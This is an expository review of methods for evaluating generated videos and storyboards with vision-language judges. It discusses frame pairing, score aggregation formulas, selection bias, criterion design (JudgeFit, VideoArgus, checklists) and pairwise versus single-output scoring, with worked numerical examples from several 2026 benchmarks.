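Older similarity measures often combine two of these pairings. *VBench* (2023), a widely used set of tests for video generators, averages each frame's DINO similarity to the first frame and to the preceding one. *Memento* also weights the two equally. For the fading jacket, this average would be 0.8, but that score alone does not show that neighbouring frames match well while the first and last frames do not.

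Zhang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *Towards Subject Consistency over Dynamic Subject Sets in Video Generation*, measure the two kinds of change separately. They track each object through a video and compare its image features between frames, without using a VLM. One of their measures averages the change between neighbouring frames, and another compares the end of an object's track with its start. For the commercial model Kling 3.0, the change from start to end was larger in 15-second videos than in 5-second ones (0.300 against 0.249, where 0 means no change). The change between neighbouring frames was slightly smaller (0.101 against 0.108), so comparing only neighbouring frames would make the longer videos look slightly more consistent.

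Zhang and colleagues also made 30-second test videos in which 20 simple shapes enter one after another and stay for 10 seconds each. Some shapes change slowly into others, such as a circle into a triangle. When these slow changes were the only fault, the measures based on neighbouring frames hardly detected them. When the researchers added sudden faults, the start-to-end measure rose with the share of faulty shapes, while the VBench score stayed almost the same. VBench compares every frame with the first, but it compares whole frames, and a shape that enters after 20 seconds is not in the first one. Zhang and colleagues therefore compare each object with its own opening frames. They average the features of several such frames so that one bad frame affects the comparison less.

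Storyboards judged by a VLM show a similar pattern. Mondal and colleagues scored the architecture of a location separately for consecutive shots and for shots in which it returns after a gap. One system they tested gives Gemini the previous picture and a portrait of each character before it draws the next shot. On their own test set, this system scored 4.48 out of 5 for consecutive shots and 3.83 for returns. That set has only five stories, but returns also scored lower on two larger sets, by 0.52 and 0.63. Copying from the previous picture apparently keeps consecutive shots similar but doesn't preserve the location over a longer stretch.

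### Changes that the story requires

Comparison with the first frame catches the fading jacket, but it also penalises changes that belong in the story. In an example from Mondal and colleagues, Lena wears a blue dress in the first two shots of a museum theft, a security jacket in the next two, and the dress again in the fifth. If every picture follows the script and the judge gives 5 for the same outfit and 1 for a completely different one, comparing shots 2 to 5 with the first gives clothing scores of 5, 1, 1 and 5, an average of 3. A storyboard that ignores the script and leaves her in the blue dress throughout gets a perfect 5.

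The pairing has to take the script into account. Comparing neighbours does not help, because the scores are then 5, 1, 5 and 1, which also average 3. Comparing all pairs gives an average of 2.6.

Mondal and colleagues compare a character's consecutive appearances unless the story requires a change. Taken literally, this rule would drop the comparisons between shots 2 and 3 and between shots 4 and 5, so no comparison would check whether Lena's dress in shot 5 is the one she wore before. It would be better to compare each shot with the most recent earlier shot in which she should be wearing the same outfit, which for shot 5 is shot 2. Their system already plans her outfit for every shot, and a program could pick the pairs from that plan. Her face should not change, so the face prompt can still use every pair of consecutive appearances. A separate question is needed to check whether she is wearing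 a security jacket in shot 3.

Objects raise the same problem, since the thief takes a golden artefact from its display case. The judge counts the movable objects that match in both frames, and the rubric divides that count by the number of movable objects in the frame with fewer. If the first frame has five objects and the second has four of them, the score is 4/4, or 100%. The theft therefore doesn't lower the score, but a lamp vanishing for no reason wouldn't lower it either.

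### Sequences that avoid the test

A video can also score well because nothing happens in it. *MBench* (2026), a test of memory in video models, includes a case in which a character should disappear and come back. In one video the character never leaves, and its appearance stays more consistent than in a video that follows the instructions. The benchmark therefore checks that the event took place before it counts the score.

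*WorldArena* (2026), which tests video models for robotics, lowers the score of a still video by a formula:

final score = consistency × min(1, motion / threshold)

A video with a consistency of 0.95 and half the required motion scores 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475. This penalty makes sense when a robot arm should be moving, but it would wrongly lower the score of a story in which someone sits and reads. Checking for the specific event works in more cases, but someone has to write a check for each one.

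### Scanning a video in short windows

He, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *VGI-Bench*, combine a check of progress with a search for errors. They give a video model a picture and a task, such as driving a toy car through a maze without crossing the walls. The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, scores each result in several steps:

1. It looks at the whole video at two frames per second and rates the task as complete (1), partly complete (0.5) or failed (0). This is the completeness score.
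2. It goes through the video again at four frames per second, in windows of ten frames. Each window shares one frame with the next. The judge comments on what it sees against a checklist and lists any frames that need a closer look.
3. It re-examines the moments around those frames at eight frames per second.
4. In a final call without images, it reads all the comments and counts the separate violations of each checklist item. If two windows report the same wall crossing, it counts once.
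5. A program gives each item a score of 1/(x + 1), where x is the number of violations. No violations give 1, one gives 0.5 and two give 0.33. The average over the items is the rubric score.
6. The final score is completeness times the rubric score.

A ten-second video has 40 frames at the rate used in step 2, which makes five windows. Judging these takes far fewer calls than judging all 780 pairs of frames. Each call also includes the starting picture, so the judge can compare a late frame with the beginning as well as with its neighbours. Without that picture, the judge could miss a wall that shifts slightly from window to window.

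He and colleagues tell the judge not to guess what happened between two frames. If the car may have crossed a wall between them, the judge has to list both frames for step 3. Otherwise, a judge that sees the car on one side of a wall and then on the other could easily report a crossing that no frame shows.

The researchers tested parts of the method separately, which most published checks do not do. Annotators ranked sets of three videos, which gave more than 1,100 pairs with a clear preference. The full method agreed with 73.2% of these preferences. Agreement fell to 69.5% without the closer look and to 68.3% without the windows. The second drop amounts to more than 50 pairs, so it is probably not due to chance, though pairs from the same set share videos. The researchers had removed pairs on which two annotators contradicted each other, which probably raised all three figures.

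They multiply the two scores so that success on one cannot make up for failure on the other. Suppose the car never moves. It breaks no walls and does not jump, so it may violate only two of the five maze items, the ones about turning at junctions and stopping on the goal. Its rubric score is then (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 5, or 0.8. Averaging this with a completeness score of 0 would give 0.4, but multiplying them gives 0.

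Multiplying the scores protects less against rule violations than against incomplete tasks. If the car reaches the goal after driving through one wall, and the judge still rates the task as complete, the rubric score and the final score are both 0.9. Only the completeness score can reduce the product to zero, because 1/(x + 1) never reaches zero. A stricter measure in the same study counts a video as a success only if both scores are perfect. The best model, Seedance 2.0, has an average final score of 51.0 out of 100, but only 14.0% of its videos pass the stricter test.

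The order of the steps also matters, because multiplying each video's scores and then averaging the products gives a different result from averaging first. Suppose one video scores 1 for completeness and 1 on the rubric, and another scores 0 and 0.5. The products are 1 and 0, which average 0.5. The separate averages are 0.5 and 0.75, which multiply to 0.375. For Seedance 2.0, the average of the products is 51.0, while the separate averages, 70.5 and 68.6, multiply to 48.4. Averaging the products is better because the goal is for the same video to do well on both.

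### Aligned pairs and a dated checklist

Windows suit a search for errors that could occur anywhere. If a correct video exists, the judge can instead look for particular events at known times. *CineRecon* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can rebuild a video as an animated 3D scene. Its judge uses reference-guided scoring, comparing the rebuilt video with the original.

The researchers selected 360 clips of up to two seconds from 50 videos. For each clip, a program picks matching frames from the original and the rebuilt version and stacks each pair in one image, with the original on top. It always includes the start and end of the clip, the frames that each checklist item needs as evidence, and the frames around any cut. It then adds more frames at about eight per second, up to a limit of 50 pairs. The judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, receives the pairs in chronological order.

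Every checklist item names a subject, a frame or interval, and the frames that serve as evidence. A list labels the subjects Person A, Person B and so on, and the judge must match each label to the same figure throughout the clip. Otherwise, it could pass Person A's clothing and position items by checking them against different figures. The judge rates each item as unsatisfied (0), partly satisfied (0.5) or fully satisfied (1).

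In one clip, Person A sits on a dirt road while Person B crouches nearby and puts a hand on the ground. The agent's version shows both people in the right places, and Person B wears the right clothes and crouches, but the hand never touches the ground. The judge penalizes this in two of the eight items that the researchers print. One is about the hand's position in the last frame and lowers the score for static content, and the other is about the whole crouching movement and lowers the score for motion.

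Wang and colleagues average the item scores within each clip and then across clips. They do this separately for camera, static content and motion, and give the three results equal weight. In one version of the task, only 703 of the 20,021 items concern motion, so a simple average of all items would give motion 3.5% of the weight instead of a third. That would favour agents that put the right objects in place but get the action wrong. Motion was the hardest part for the agents. It was also the part where the judge's ranking of 12 models agreed least with people's, with a rank correlation of 0.83, compared with 0.97 for static content.

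When a request fails or a video is unreadable, the program tries again and records the failure separately. It never scores these failures as 0, because that would make a technical fault look like a bad picture.

### Mean, minimum and product

The same choice of formula arises whenever a judge scores several criteria. Suppose that three pairs of frames have these scores for identity, appearance and geometry:

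| Scores | Mean | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.3 | 0.24 |
| 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.7 | 0.34 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.9 | 0.73 |

The first two pairs have the same mean score, although the first has a serious fault in its geometry. Averaging is reasonable if a high score on one criterion can make up for a low score on another, as it might for slight errors in colour or texture, but it is a bad choice if a single failure, such as the wrong face, ruins the result.

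The minimum exposes that failure but doesn't reflect the other scores, so a generator that improves on two criteria out of three may not raise its score. A single mistake by the judge can also lower the minimum. If the judge has a 5% chance of wrongly giving a good pair a low score, independently for each pair, the chance of at least one such mistake is 23% (1 − 0.95⁵) with five pairs and 54% with 15. Long sequences will therefore tend to have lower minimums than equally good short ones. A second look at the lowest-scoring pairs, like the closer inspection in VGI-Bench, would correct some of these wrong low scores.

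The product of the scores responds to every criterion and penalises a low score heavily, but it shrinks as criteria are added. Three scores of 0.9 give 0.73, and six give 0.53. Taking the nth root of a product of n scores corrects this, giving 0.9 in both cases. The scale must also start at zero if a failed criterion is to bring the product to zero. On a scale from 1 to 5, the worst possible score multiplies the others by 1, which leaves their product unchanged.

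Missing scores can distort the results of any of these formulas. Mondal and colleagues average the scores for face, clothing, and hair and body, leaving out any that the judge could not give. If the face scores 2 and the other two score 5, the average is 4. If the character turns away and the judge cannot score the wrong face, the average rises to 5. The results should therefore include the number of comparisons used in each average.

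Often there is no need to combine the scores for different criteria, and Si and colleagues report theirs separately. A single number is necessary when a program has to make a choice.

### Why the winning candidate is overrated

The storyboard system of Mondal and colleagues generates several candidate pictures for every shot. A VLM gives each candidate four scores from 1 to 5, for how well it matches the description, the characters, the background and the objects. The system keeps the candidate with the highest average.

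Suppose that there are three candidates and that all of them deserve 4 on every criterion. The judge gets three of the four scores right each time. The remaining score is 3, 4 or 5 with equal probability, so each candidate's average is 3.75, 4.00 or 4.25. The winner has 4.25 unless none of the three candidates was lucky, which gives these probabilities:

- 4.25: 1 − (2/3)³ = 19/27
- 4.00: (2/3)³ − (1/3)³ = 7/27
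- 3.75: (1/3)³ = 1/27

The winner's average score is therefore 4 + 0.25 × (19/27 − 1/27), or about 4.17. The judge does not score too high on average, but the chosen picture is overrated by 0.17 points because the system picks the one with the most favorable error. With ten candidates, the overrating rises to almost 0.25 points. If the candidates differ in quality, selection does find better pictures on average, but part of the winner's lead still comes from scoring error.

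The remedy is to score the chosen picture again and report only the new score. A second call to the same judge is enough when its errors vary randomly from run to run, but if the judge consistently overlooks the same fault, the new score has to come from a different judge or from people.

Mondal and colleagues measured the benefit of selection with separate frame-comparison prompts instead of simply reusing the winning scores. On their own test set, selection raised the average character score from 4.63 to 4.91 and the background score for consecutive shots from 4.84 to 4.88. The benefit levelled off at three candidates. However, a VLM did both the selection and the measurement, so a fault that VLMs tend to miss could go undetected in both steps.

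Such a fault can also spread to later shots, because the system uses images of the characters, location and objects from each winning picture as references for them. If Lena's dress has the wrong collar in the winning picture, it may have the same collar in later ones, and a judge that compares those pictures with each other will find that the collars match.

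## Fitting the criteria to the task and to the judge

Every formula for combining scores treats each criterion as a separate measurement. This works only if the judge can see what each criterion measures and does not simply repeat one answer for several criteria.

### Three scores, one piece of information

Suppose a judge compares three pairs of frames from the museum story, scoring the face, the clothing and the room. It gives the first pair 0.9 on all three criteria, the second 0.6 and the third 0.3. Because the three scores are always the same, they provide no more information than one. A developer cannot tell from them whether the generator has more trouble with faces or with rooms.

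Criteria that overlap only partly also add less than they seem to. If the errors on k criteria all have variance σ², and any two of them have correlation r, the error variance of the average score is

σ² × (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

If the errors on three criteria are uncorrelated, the average has a third of the variance of a single score. If the errors correlate at r = 0.8, the average has 87% of the variance of a single score, so the two extra criteria hardly make the result steadier.

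One possible cause is the halo effect, in which a general impression influences every score. The psychologist Edward Thorndike described it in human ratings in 1920. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), which is about judges of text, gives the effect as the main reason for scoring one criterion at a time.

Scores on different criteria can also legitimately move together, since a weak generator may get both the face and the room wrong. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) makes this point about essay scoring. The models' raw correlations between criteria ranged from 0.48 to 0.79, mostly because good essays are good in several ways. After statistical adjustment for each essay's overall quality, the average correlation was 0.264.

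Low correlations between a judge's ratings of different criteria do not prove that the judge is accurate either. In *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson had people and VLMs compare pairs of images on attributes such as style, anatomy and artifacts. People's ratings of different attributes were clearly correlated, while GPT-4o's were almost unrelated. But GPT-4o also agreed poorly with people on each attribute, with kappas between 0.11 and 0.23, and random errors alone would weaken the correlations between its ratings.

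A more direct test is to measure how often a judge gives high scores to outputs that people consider poor on one criterion. Tang, Peng and colleagues (2026) did this for single images in *An Evolutionary Agentic Approach for Open-ended Image Quality Perception*. Of the images that people rated 3 or lower out of 5, Qwen2.5-VL-7B rated an average of 44.4% at 4 or higher across six criteria, including legible text and consistent lighting. This share fell to 8.6% when the judge answered several concrete questions about each criterion and compared the image with two others that people had already rated.

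A judge that scores everything too high would also do badly on this test, so the 44.4% is not purely a halo effect. Part of the improvement could come from the two comparison images, because their human ratings set the top and bottom of the judge's scale. But the rank correlation with people also rose, from 0.501 to 0.666, and shifting or stretching the scale could not change the order of the images.

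In *WorldReasonBench*, Wu, Cui and colleagues (2026) had a VLM score whole videos for reasoning, consistency over time and visual appeal. Scores from a single call covering all three criteria agreed with human judgments at least as well as scores from a separate call for each, and required a third as many calls. Separate calls may still help to show what went wrong, but this result gives no reason to expect a more accurate total from them.

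### Criteria that the judge cannot see

Some criteria, such as anatomical correctness, can exceed the judge's abilities. Parthasarathy and colleagues rendered a 3D human body in normal poses and in poses with impossible joint angles, then asked a human evaluator and two models whether each body was correct. The human was right 78.2% of the time, GPT-4o 51.6% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 52.0%, when guessing would give 50%. The models often rejected ordinary movements such as running or kicking a ball. When they were asked to estimate the joint angles first, their estimates were reasonable, but their verdicts did not really improve.

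These models are old, and newer ones may do better. But a judge will still return a score for anatomy whether or not it can assess anatomy, and the only way to find out if it can is to compare its scores with human ratings on each criterion.

### JudgeFit

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Each Judge Its Own Yardstick*, use such comparisons to give each judge its own criteria. Their method, JudgeFit, applies to the physical realism of whole generated videos, so it is a form of single-output scoring. The human ratings, from 1 to 5, come from a public collection called VideoPhy-2. The method works as follows:

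1. The judge watches 200 videos and lists the physics errors that it notices, without any criteria to guide it.
2. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, groups these errors into named criteria with definitions, usually about four. An error that the judge never mentions does not become a criterion.
3. The judge scores every video on every criterion for the severity of its errors, from 0 to 5. It does this three times, and a program averages the results.
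4. A ridge regression, which is a weighted sum with a penalty on large weights, predicts the human ratings from these scores. The researchers repeatedly fit it on four fifths of the videos and check it on the rest.
5. Gemini reads a report on the weak criteria and proposes two revised lists. It can drop a criterion whose scores have almost no correlation with the human ratings (below 0.10 in either direction), redefine one whose weight keeps changing sign, and merge two whose scores have a correlation above 0.6. It can also add or split criteria if the worst predictions share an error that the list does not cover.
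6. The judge scores the videos again with each revised list. The program keeps the better list if it improves the selection objective, and the process stops after three rounds at most.

Gemini has access to the human ratings while it edits the criteria, but the judge does not. Agreement can therefore improve only if the new wording gives the judge something it can score.

The selection objective is

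J = ρ(criteria) + [ρ(criteria) − ρ(average)]

Here ρ(criteria) is the rank correlation between the human ratings and the prediction from the separate criteria. ρ(average) is the same correlation when the prediction uses only the plain average of the criteria, which stands for a general impression of how flawed the video looks. The part in brackets rewards only what the separate criteria add to that average. Suppose one list reaches 0.40 with its separate criteria and 0.38 with their average, while another reaches 0.37 and 0.27. J is 0.42 for the first list and 0.47 for the second, so the program picks the second even though its predictions agree slightly less with the human ratings.

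The objective discourages a halo effect but does not rule it out, although Cao and colleagues write that it rejects a list that improves only by collapsing into one overall impression. If the two correlations go from 0.30 and 0.25 to 0.38 and 0.38, J rises from 0.35 to 0.38 even though the criteria no longer add anything to their average.

### How much JudgeFit helped

Cao and colleagues tested 16 VLMs on 300 videos, with equal numbers at each of the five human ratings. They used 200 to build the lists and held out the other 100 for the final test. For comparison, each judge also scored the videos with a fixed list of four areas of physics from an earlier benchmark. The table gives the rank correlation with people on the held-out videos:

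| Criteria | Average of 16 judges | Gemini 3 Flash with thinking | GLM-4.6V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of four areas | 0.239 | 0.346 | 0.116 |
| The judge's own list before editing | 0.274 | 0.372 | 0.132 |
| The list after editing | 0.315 | 0.484 | 0.138 |

All 16 judges did better with their edited lists than with the fixed one. The correlation rose by 32% to 0.315, which is still weak. If both sets of scores followed a bell curve, a judge at that level would put two random videos in the right order about 61% of the time, compared with 58% for the fixed list, 67% for the best judge and 50% for guessing. These rates are too low for deciding reliably which of two particular videos is more realistic.

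With 100 videos, a single correlation has a standard error of about 0.1, so a gain of 0.02 for one judge means little. The improvement across all 16 judges is more convincing, although their results are not independent because they share the same test videos.

It is less clear that each judge needs its own list. None of the three kinds of list tested was edited once and then given to every judge. The fixed list also suited the videos poorly, since the judges found errors mainly in mechanics and barely used the other three areas. A shared list written for these videos might have achieved much of the gain. The edited lists also have a lot in common. Of the 24 physical concepts they mention, 21 appear in the lists of at least three judges, and momentum, trajectory and rigidity each appear in 15 of the 16.

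A list that suits the judge may also leave out part of the task. Only two lists mention buoyancy and only two mention surface tension, so most judges would score a video of a floating stone without a criterion that covers it. If a judge of the museum story cannot tell when a window has vanished, removing room layout from its rubric might raise its agreement with people, but then nobody would check the windows. It would be better to keep the criterion, record that this judge cannot score it, and give it to a different judge or a person.

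Cao and colleagues also split the sixteen judges at the median by how severe they find the errors, with eight in each half. They call the judges that assign higher severity "lenient" and those that assign lower severity "strict", the reverse of ordinary use. The higher-severity judges also put a wider gap between the worst and best videos. The two halves agreed with people about equally well. Because the split only compares the judges with each other, the labels do not show whether any judge is harsher than people are.

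### The case for one shared rubric

Judges are hard to compare when each has its own list of criteria. If one judge scores momentum and another scores rigidity, a 3 from each means two different things. JudgeFit's regression converts each judge's scores into a predicted human rating, which puts the totals on a common scale but not the individual criteria. A team that replaces its judge with a newer model would also be unable to compare the new criterion scores with the old ones.

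A shared rubric can make judges nearly interchangeable, at least for written exam answers. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found that with one, the choice of judge accounted for only 0.2% of the variance in scores. Without the rubric, scores rose and the judges' scores diverged. But nearly all of the rubric's benefit came from the official answer it contained, and a picture of a museum gallery has no official answer. The result probably applies best to reference-guided scoring, where the judge has a correct image.

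Shared criteria can also come from people instead of judges. *VisionQ* (2026) has a vocabulary of 51 visual criteria, which its developers built from 9,228 claims in computer vision papers. The emphasis varies by task. In papers on 3D reconstruction, 57.8% of claims concern three criteria for the form of objects, while in papers on 2D generation, 30.2% concern a single criterion for matching the prompt. Evaluators with a common vocabulary therefore still need to select criteria for each task, much as *Vision2Code* (2026) uses a separate rubric for each dataset.

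### A new rubric for every input

*VideoArgus* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fits the criteria to each input. Claude Opus 4.8 writes a rubric from the prompt and any reference pictures or source video before it receives any outputs. If it received the outputs first, it might write criteria that happened to favour one of them. The same rubric applies to every video made from that input, so the scores remain comparable between generators.

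Each criterion has a concrete requirement, a rule for scoring it from 0 to 10, a list of likely failures and a plan for collecting evidence. The plan may include tracking an object, reading text in the picture or asking a VLM a question. Qwen3.6-27B then scores each criterion separately, without information about its importance.

A program averages the scores with weights of 1, 2 or 3. Some criteria are "hard", which means that failing them limits the final score:

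final score = ½ × average + ½ × min(average, lowest cap)

The lowest cap is taken only from the hard criteria that the video has failed. If the average is 8 and the video fails a hard criterion with a cap of 4, the final score is ½ × 8 + ½ × 4 = 6. Failing a hard criterion therefore lowers the score more than it would in a plain average, but a video with the wrong person in it could still get a 6.

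On 210 inputs from existing benchmarks, the generated rubrics had an average of 11.68 criteria, compared with 4.98 in rubrics written by people. Both had similar numbers of hard criteria (2.09 and 2.27, respectively). Zeng and colleagues take the higher total as a sign of broader coverage, but the count alone cannot establish that. A writer can split "the same woman in the same dress" into four criteria without covering anything new, and if the four scores always move together, they provide no more information than one.

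The comparison with human scores is stronger evidence. Fifteen annotators scored six videos for each input, or 1,260 in all. For every input, the researchers calculated the rank correlation between the human and automatic scores of the six videos, then averaged over inputs:

| Task | Inputs | Evaluator from the original benchmark | VideoArgus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video from text | 48 | 0.162 | 0.496 |
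| Video from text and a first frame | 48 | −0.060 | 0.605 |
| Video from text and pictures of a subject | 48 | 0.524 | 0.631 |
| Video editing from text | 56 | 0.548 | 0.608 |
| Video editing from text and pictures of a subject | 10 | 0.686 | 0.749 |

The original evaluators used different models, prompts and formulas, so the table compares whole systems and does not isolate the effect of the rubrics. When a VLM answered questions instead of the special tools, the correlations were between 0.436 and 0.715, still higher than the original evaluator's on every task, so the tools are not the main reason for the difference.

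Zeng and colleagues also replaced the model that writes the rubrics and the model that applies them. The rankings of six generators had an average correlation of 0.909 across rubric writers and 0.931 across judges. In a ranking of six, swapping two neighbours lowers the correlation by 0.057, so these averages equal between one and two swaps.

Rubrics of this kind would help with changes that a story requires, such as the security jacket that Lena wears in the middle of the museum theft. They are less suited to details that the generator adds. If the script does not mention a doorway, a rubric based on the script will not include a question about one, even if a doorway appears in the first picture and disappears by the third. Questions based on the first picture could cover it, but they would differ from one generator to the next.

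### Yes-or-no checklists

A checklist replaces the scale with yes-or-no questions. *MDMR-Bench* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses one to judge single images generated from several reference pictures. Gemini 3 Pro writes the questions from the instruction and the references. Some are about the whole image and others about a detail, such as whether a jacket's texture matches its reference. The questions fall under five headings, including consistency with the references and the absence of unrequested changes, and the score for each heading is based on the share of "yes" answers.

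Five people answered 5,924 of these questions about 800 images, and their majority answers served as the standard for testing the judge. Gemini 3 Pro matched the majority on 85.3% of the questions and contradicted it on roughly 870, with a kappa of 0.642. These figures imply that chance alone would produce about 59% agreement, so the judge covered a little under two thirds of the distance from chance to perfect agreement. GPT-5.4 matched the majority about as often (85.4%) but had a lower kappa of 0.618. The five people agreed well with each other (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.88), so unclear questions are unlikely to explain most of the judge's errors.

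A separate audit supports this. Five auditors examined 2,962 questions and found only 37 (1.25%) wrong, ambiguous or impossible to answer. But they checked only the questions on the list, so the audit could not show whether any were missing.

Yes-or-no answers also hide the size of a fault. A slightly different collar and an entirely different dress may both get a "no" to the question "Is she wearing the same dress?" More detailed questions recover some of the difference but may count one fault several times.

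Zheng and colleagues phrase every question so that "yes" is the good answer. This simplifies the scoring, but a judge that tends to answer "yes" would overrate every image. Wu and colleagues avoid giving the answer away in WorldReasonBench. A VLM answers questions about what happens in a video, and a separate language model compares its answers with the expected ones. Ranking eleven video generators by their share of correct answers gave an order similar to people's, with a rank correlation of 0.927.

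Even a precise question may not be enough if the judge answers from a quick impression. *GenOlympiad* (2026), which uses pass-or-fail questions about single generated images, reports 95.3% agreement with people over 365 questions. For 117 questions that depended on specific visual evidence, agreement was 91.5% when the procedure tied the answer to evidence in the image, but 68.4% when the VLM was asked directly.

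## Scoring one output or choosing between two

A judge that overlooks a fault in one image may notice it when a correct version is beside it. Several studies have compared single-output scoring with pairwise choice for this reason. Most found that pairwise choice works better, although a test on shuffled image sequences suggests the opposite. The size of the advantage depends heavily on how each study counts ties and errors. Most of the evidence comes from single images, edits and whole videos, not from frame comparison.

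### Planting errors in correct images

Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, ran a perturbation test, in which they added known errors to outputs and checked whether the judge's verdict changed. Their collection, FOCUS, has over 4,000 altered outputs, including about 1,700 written answers about images and about 2,400 generated images. For each altered image, Gemini-3-Pro-Image drew a picture from a text prompt, Gemini-3.1-Pro wrote an instruction for a particular change, and Gemini-3-Pro-Image edited the picture to match.

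Human annotators checked every result and found a real error in 1,844 of the images, such as a blue ball that should be red, a shadow that falls towards the light or a misspelled shop sign. In another 519, the edit did not contradict the prompt, so a judge had no reason to lower the score.

Four VLMs judged the images in three formats. In single-output scoring, the judge scored the original and the altered image separately from 1 to 5. In pairwise choice, it received both and could answer that one was better, that they were equally good or that neither was acceptable. In reference-guided scoring, it scored the altered image against the original. For the first two formats, the researchers tried a plain prompt, a prompt with a general rubric or set of rules, a prompt with named criteria such as accuracy and completeness, and a prompt with both additions. The table shows the percentage of real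 errors in images that each judge missed:

| Format and prompt | Gemini-3.1-Pro | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single output, plain | 46.2 | 53.6 | 53.1 | 54.8 |
| Single output, rubric | 46.2 | 52.3 | 56.3 | 54.2 |
| Single output, criteria | 33.0 | 34.0 | 42.2 | 46.5 |
| Single output, criteria and rubric | 32.1 | 34.3 | 37.9 | 47.7 |
| Pairwise, plain | 31.5 | 31.8 | 36.1 | 32.8 |
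| Pairwise, rules | 33.8 | 32.0 | 34.5 | 32.4 |
| Pairwise, criteria | 17.7 | 24.4 | 23.6 | 25.9 |
| Pairwise, criteria and rules | 18.0 | 24.8 | 24.7 | 25.2 |
| With a reference | 21.7 | 30.0 | 27.9 | 27.8 |

Every judge missed fewer errors when choosing between two outputs than when scoring one with the same kind of prompt. Naming the criteria also helped every judge, while a general rubric made almost no difference. That rubric described five levels of overall quality, from "poor" to "excellent", so the result is weak evidence about rubrics that define each level by visible features, such as the face rubric of Mondal and colleagues.

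Errors that break the laws of physics or common sense were the hardest for the judges to catch in both single-output scoring and pairwise choice. Errors of scene coherence, such as a photorealistic person in a flat cartoon, were the easiest. The judges missed fewer errors overall in written answers about images, but they again did better with pairwise choice. Gemini missed 32.3% of the errors with a plain single-output prompt and 11.6% in pairwise choice with criteria.

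Gemini's lead on images should be read with caution. The same model wrote the instructions for the errors, so it may be better at finding the kinds of error it would suggest.

### What counts as a missed error

The percentages in the table use different definitions of a missed error. In single-output scoring, Khan and colleagues count an error as missed if the original and the altered image get the same score. In pairwise choice, they count it as missed unless the judge picks the original alone. With a reference, they count it as missed only if the judge gives the altered image a perfect score.

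A judge that answers at random therefore gets very different results:

| Format | Missed error | Misses with random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Single output, one score from 1 to 5 | Both images get the same score | 20% |
| Pairwise choice, four possible answers | The judge does not pick the original alone | 75% |
| Reference-guided, one score from 1 to 5 | The altered image gets a 5 | 20% |

A random judge that always picked one of the two images would miss 50% of the errors in pairwise choice. A judge that gave every image a 4 would miss all the errors in single-output scoring and none when scoring with a reference, even though its scores would not depend on the images in either case.

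Single-output scoring also counts an error as detected when the score changes in the wrong direction, for example when the correct red ball gets a 3 and the incorrect blue one gets a 4. When the prompt names several criteria, the judge misses an error only if all the relevant scores stay the same. A random judge, whose scores each have a 0.2 chance of staying the same, would miss only 4% of errors with two relevant criteria (0.2 × 0.2). Part of the benefit of naming criteria in this format may therefore come from having more scores that can change.

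These rules mostly favour single-output scoring, yet it had the worst results, which strengthens the case for using pairwise choice to find errors. Gemini's 17.7% is far below the 50% or 75% a judge would get by guessing, while its 21.7% with a reference is slightly above what random scores would get.

The scale may explain some of the misses in single-output scoring. With only five levels, a judge could detect a small fault and still give the image a 4. In a pairwise choice, any visible difference, however small, can decide the answer, even one unrelated to the planted error. Editing an image to plant a wrong colour, for example, can also soften its details or leave odd edges. A judge that chose the original because it was sharper would then be credited with detecting the wrong colour.

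### Preferences between equally good images

The 519 harmless edits show the cost of this sensitivity. Ideally, the judge would give both images the same score or call them equally good. The table compares Gemini's reactions to harmful and harmless edits, using the same counting rules as before:

| Format and prompt | Real errors detected | Harmless edits treated as a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Single output, plain | 53.8% | 45.3% |
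| Single output, criteria | 67.0% | 56.7% |
| Pairwise, plain | 68.5% | 72.9% |
| Pairwise, criteria | 82.3% | 85.8% |
| With a reference | 78.3% | 69.6% |

In pairwise choice with criteria, Gemini treated the images as equal for only 14.2% of the harmless edits, although the prompt allowed that answer. The other three judges did so for 11.4% to 19%. Naming the criteria made the judges more sensitive to both real errors and harmless edits. In single-output scoring, it increased how often Gemini detected real errors by 13.2 percentage points and how often it reacted to harmless edits by 11.4 points.

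How much this matters depends on how common real errors are. Suppose a developer checks 100 pairs of images, 20 with a real error and 80 with only harmless differences. At Gemini's rates, pairwise choice with criteria would find about 16 of the errors but also produce false preferences in about 69 of the harmless pairs. Plain single-output scoring would find about 11 of the errors and give the two images different scores in about 36 of the harmless pairs. With either method, most of the reported differences would be harmless.

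False preferences between equally good pictures do little harm when a program only has to pick one of several candidates, since either picture will do. They do more harm in a quality check that sends every losing picture back for repair. In a comparison of two generators, random false preferences cancel out over many pairs, but a consistent bias, such as one towards brighter colours, does not.

An edit that is harmless in FOCUS can be a serious fault in a sequence. If the prompt asks for a woman in a museum gallery and does not mention the walls, repainting them from white to green does not contradict the prompt. But if the walls change colour between two frames of the same story, a consistency judge should report it. The high rate of reactions to harmless edits might be an advantage when judging sequences, but FOCUS cannot show whether the judges reacted to the walls or to something else.

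The reference-guided results have a similar problem. The prompt has the judge score how closely the altered image matches the original, which encourages it to take points off for harmless differences. When Khan and colleagues replaced the original with another correct image that looked different, Gemini's misses fell from 21.7% to 16.5% and Qwen's from 27.8% to 17.3%. They conclude that image judges benefit from a more varied reference. Another possible explanation is that a judge rarely gives a perfect match score to two images that look quite different, whether or not one has an error.

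### More reasoning and unpunished errors

The main results use each model's highest reasoning setting. The researchers also reran the best prompts at lower settings and found that more reasoning did not reliably help. In single-output scoring of images, the medium setting missed the fewest errors and the high setting did badly. In pairwise choice, the high setting was generally worse than low or medium. The researchers could not see the models' reasoning, so they could not tell why. A long comparison may turn up more small advantages for the faulty image, but this is only a guess.

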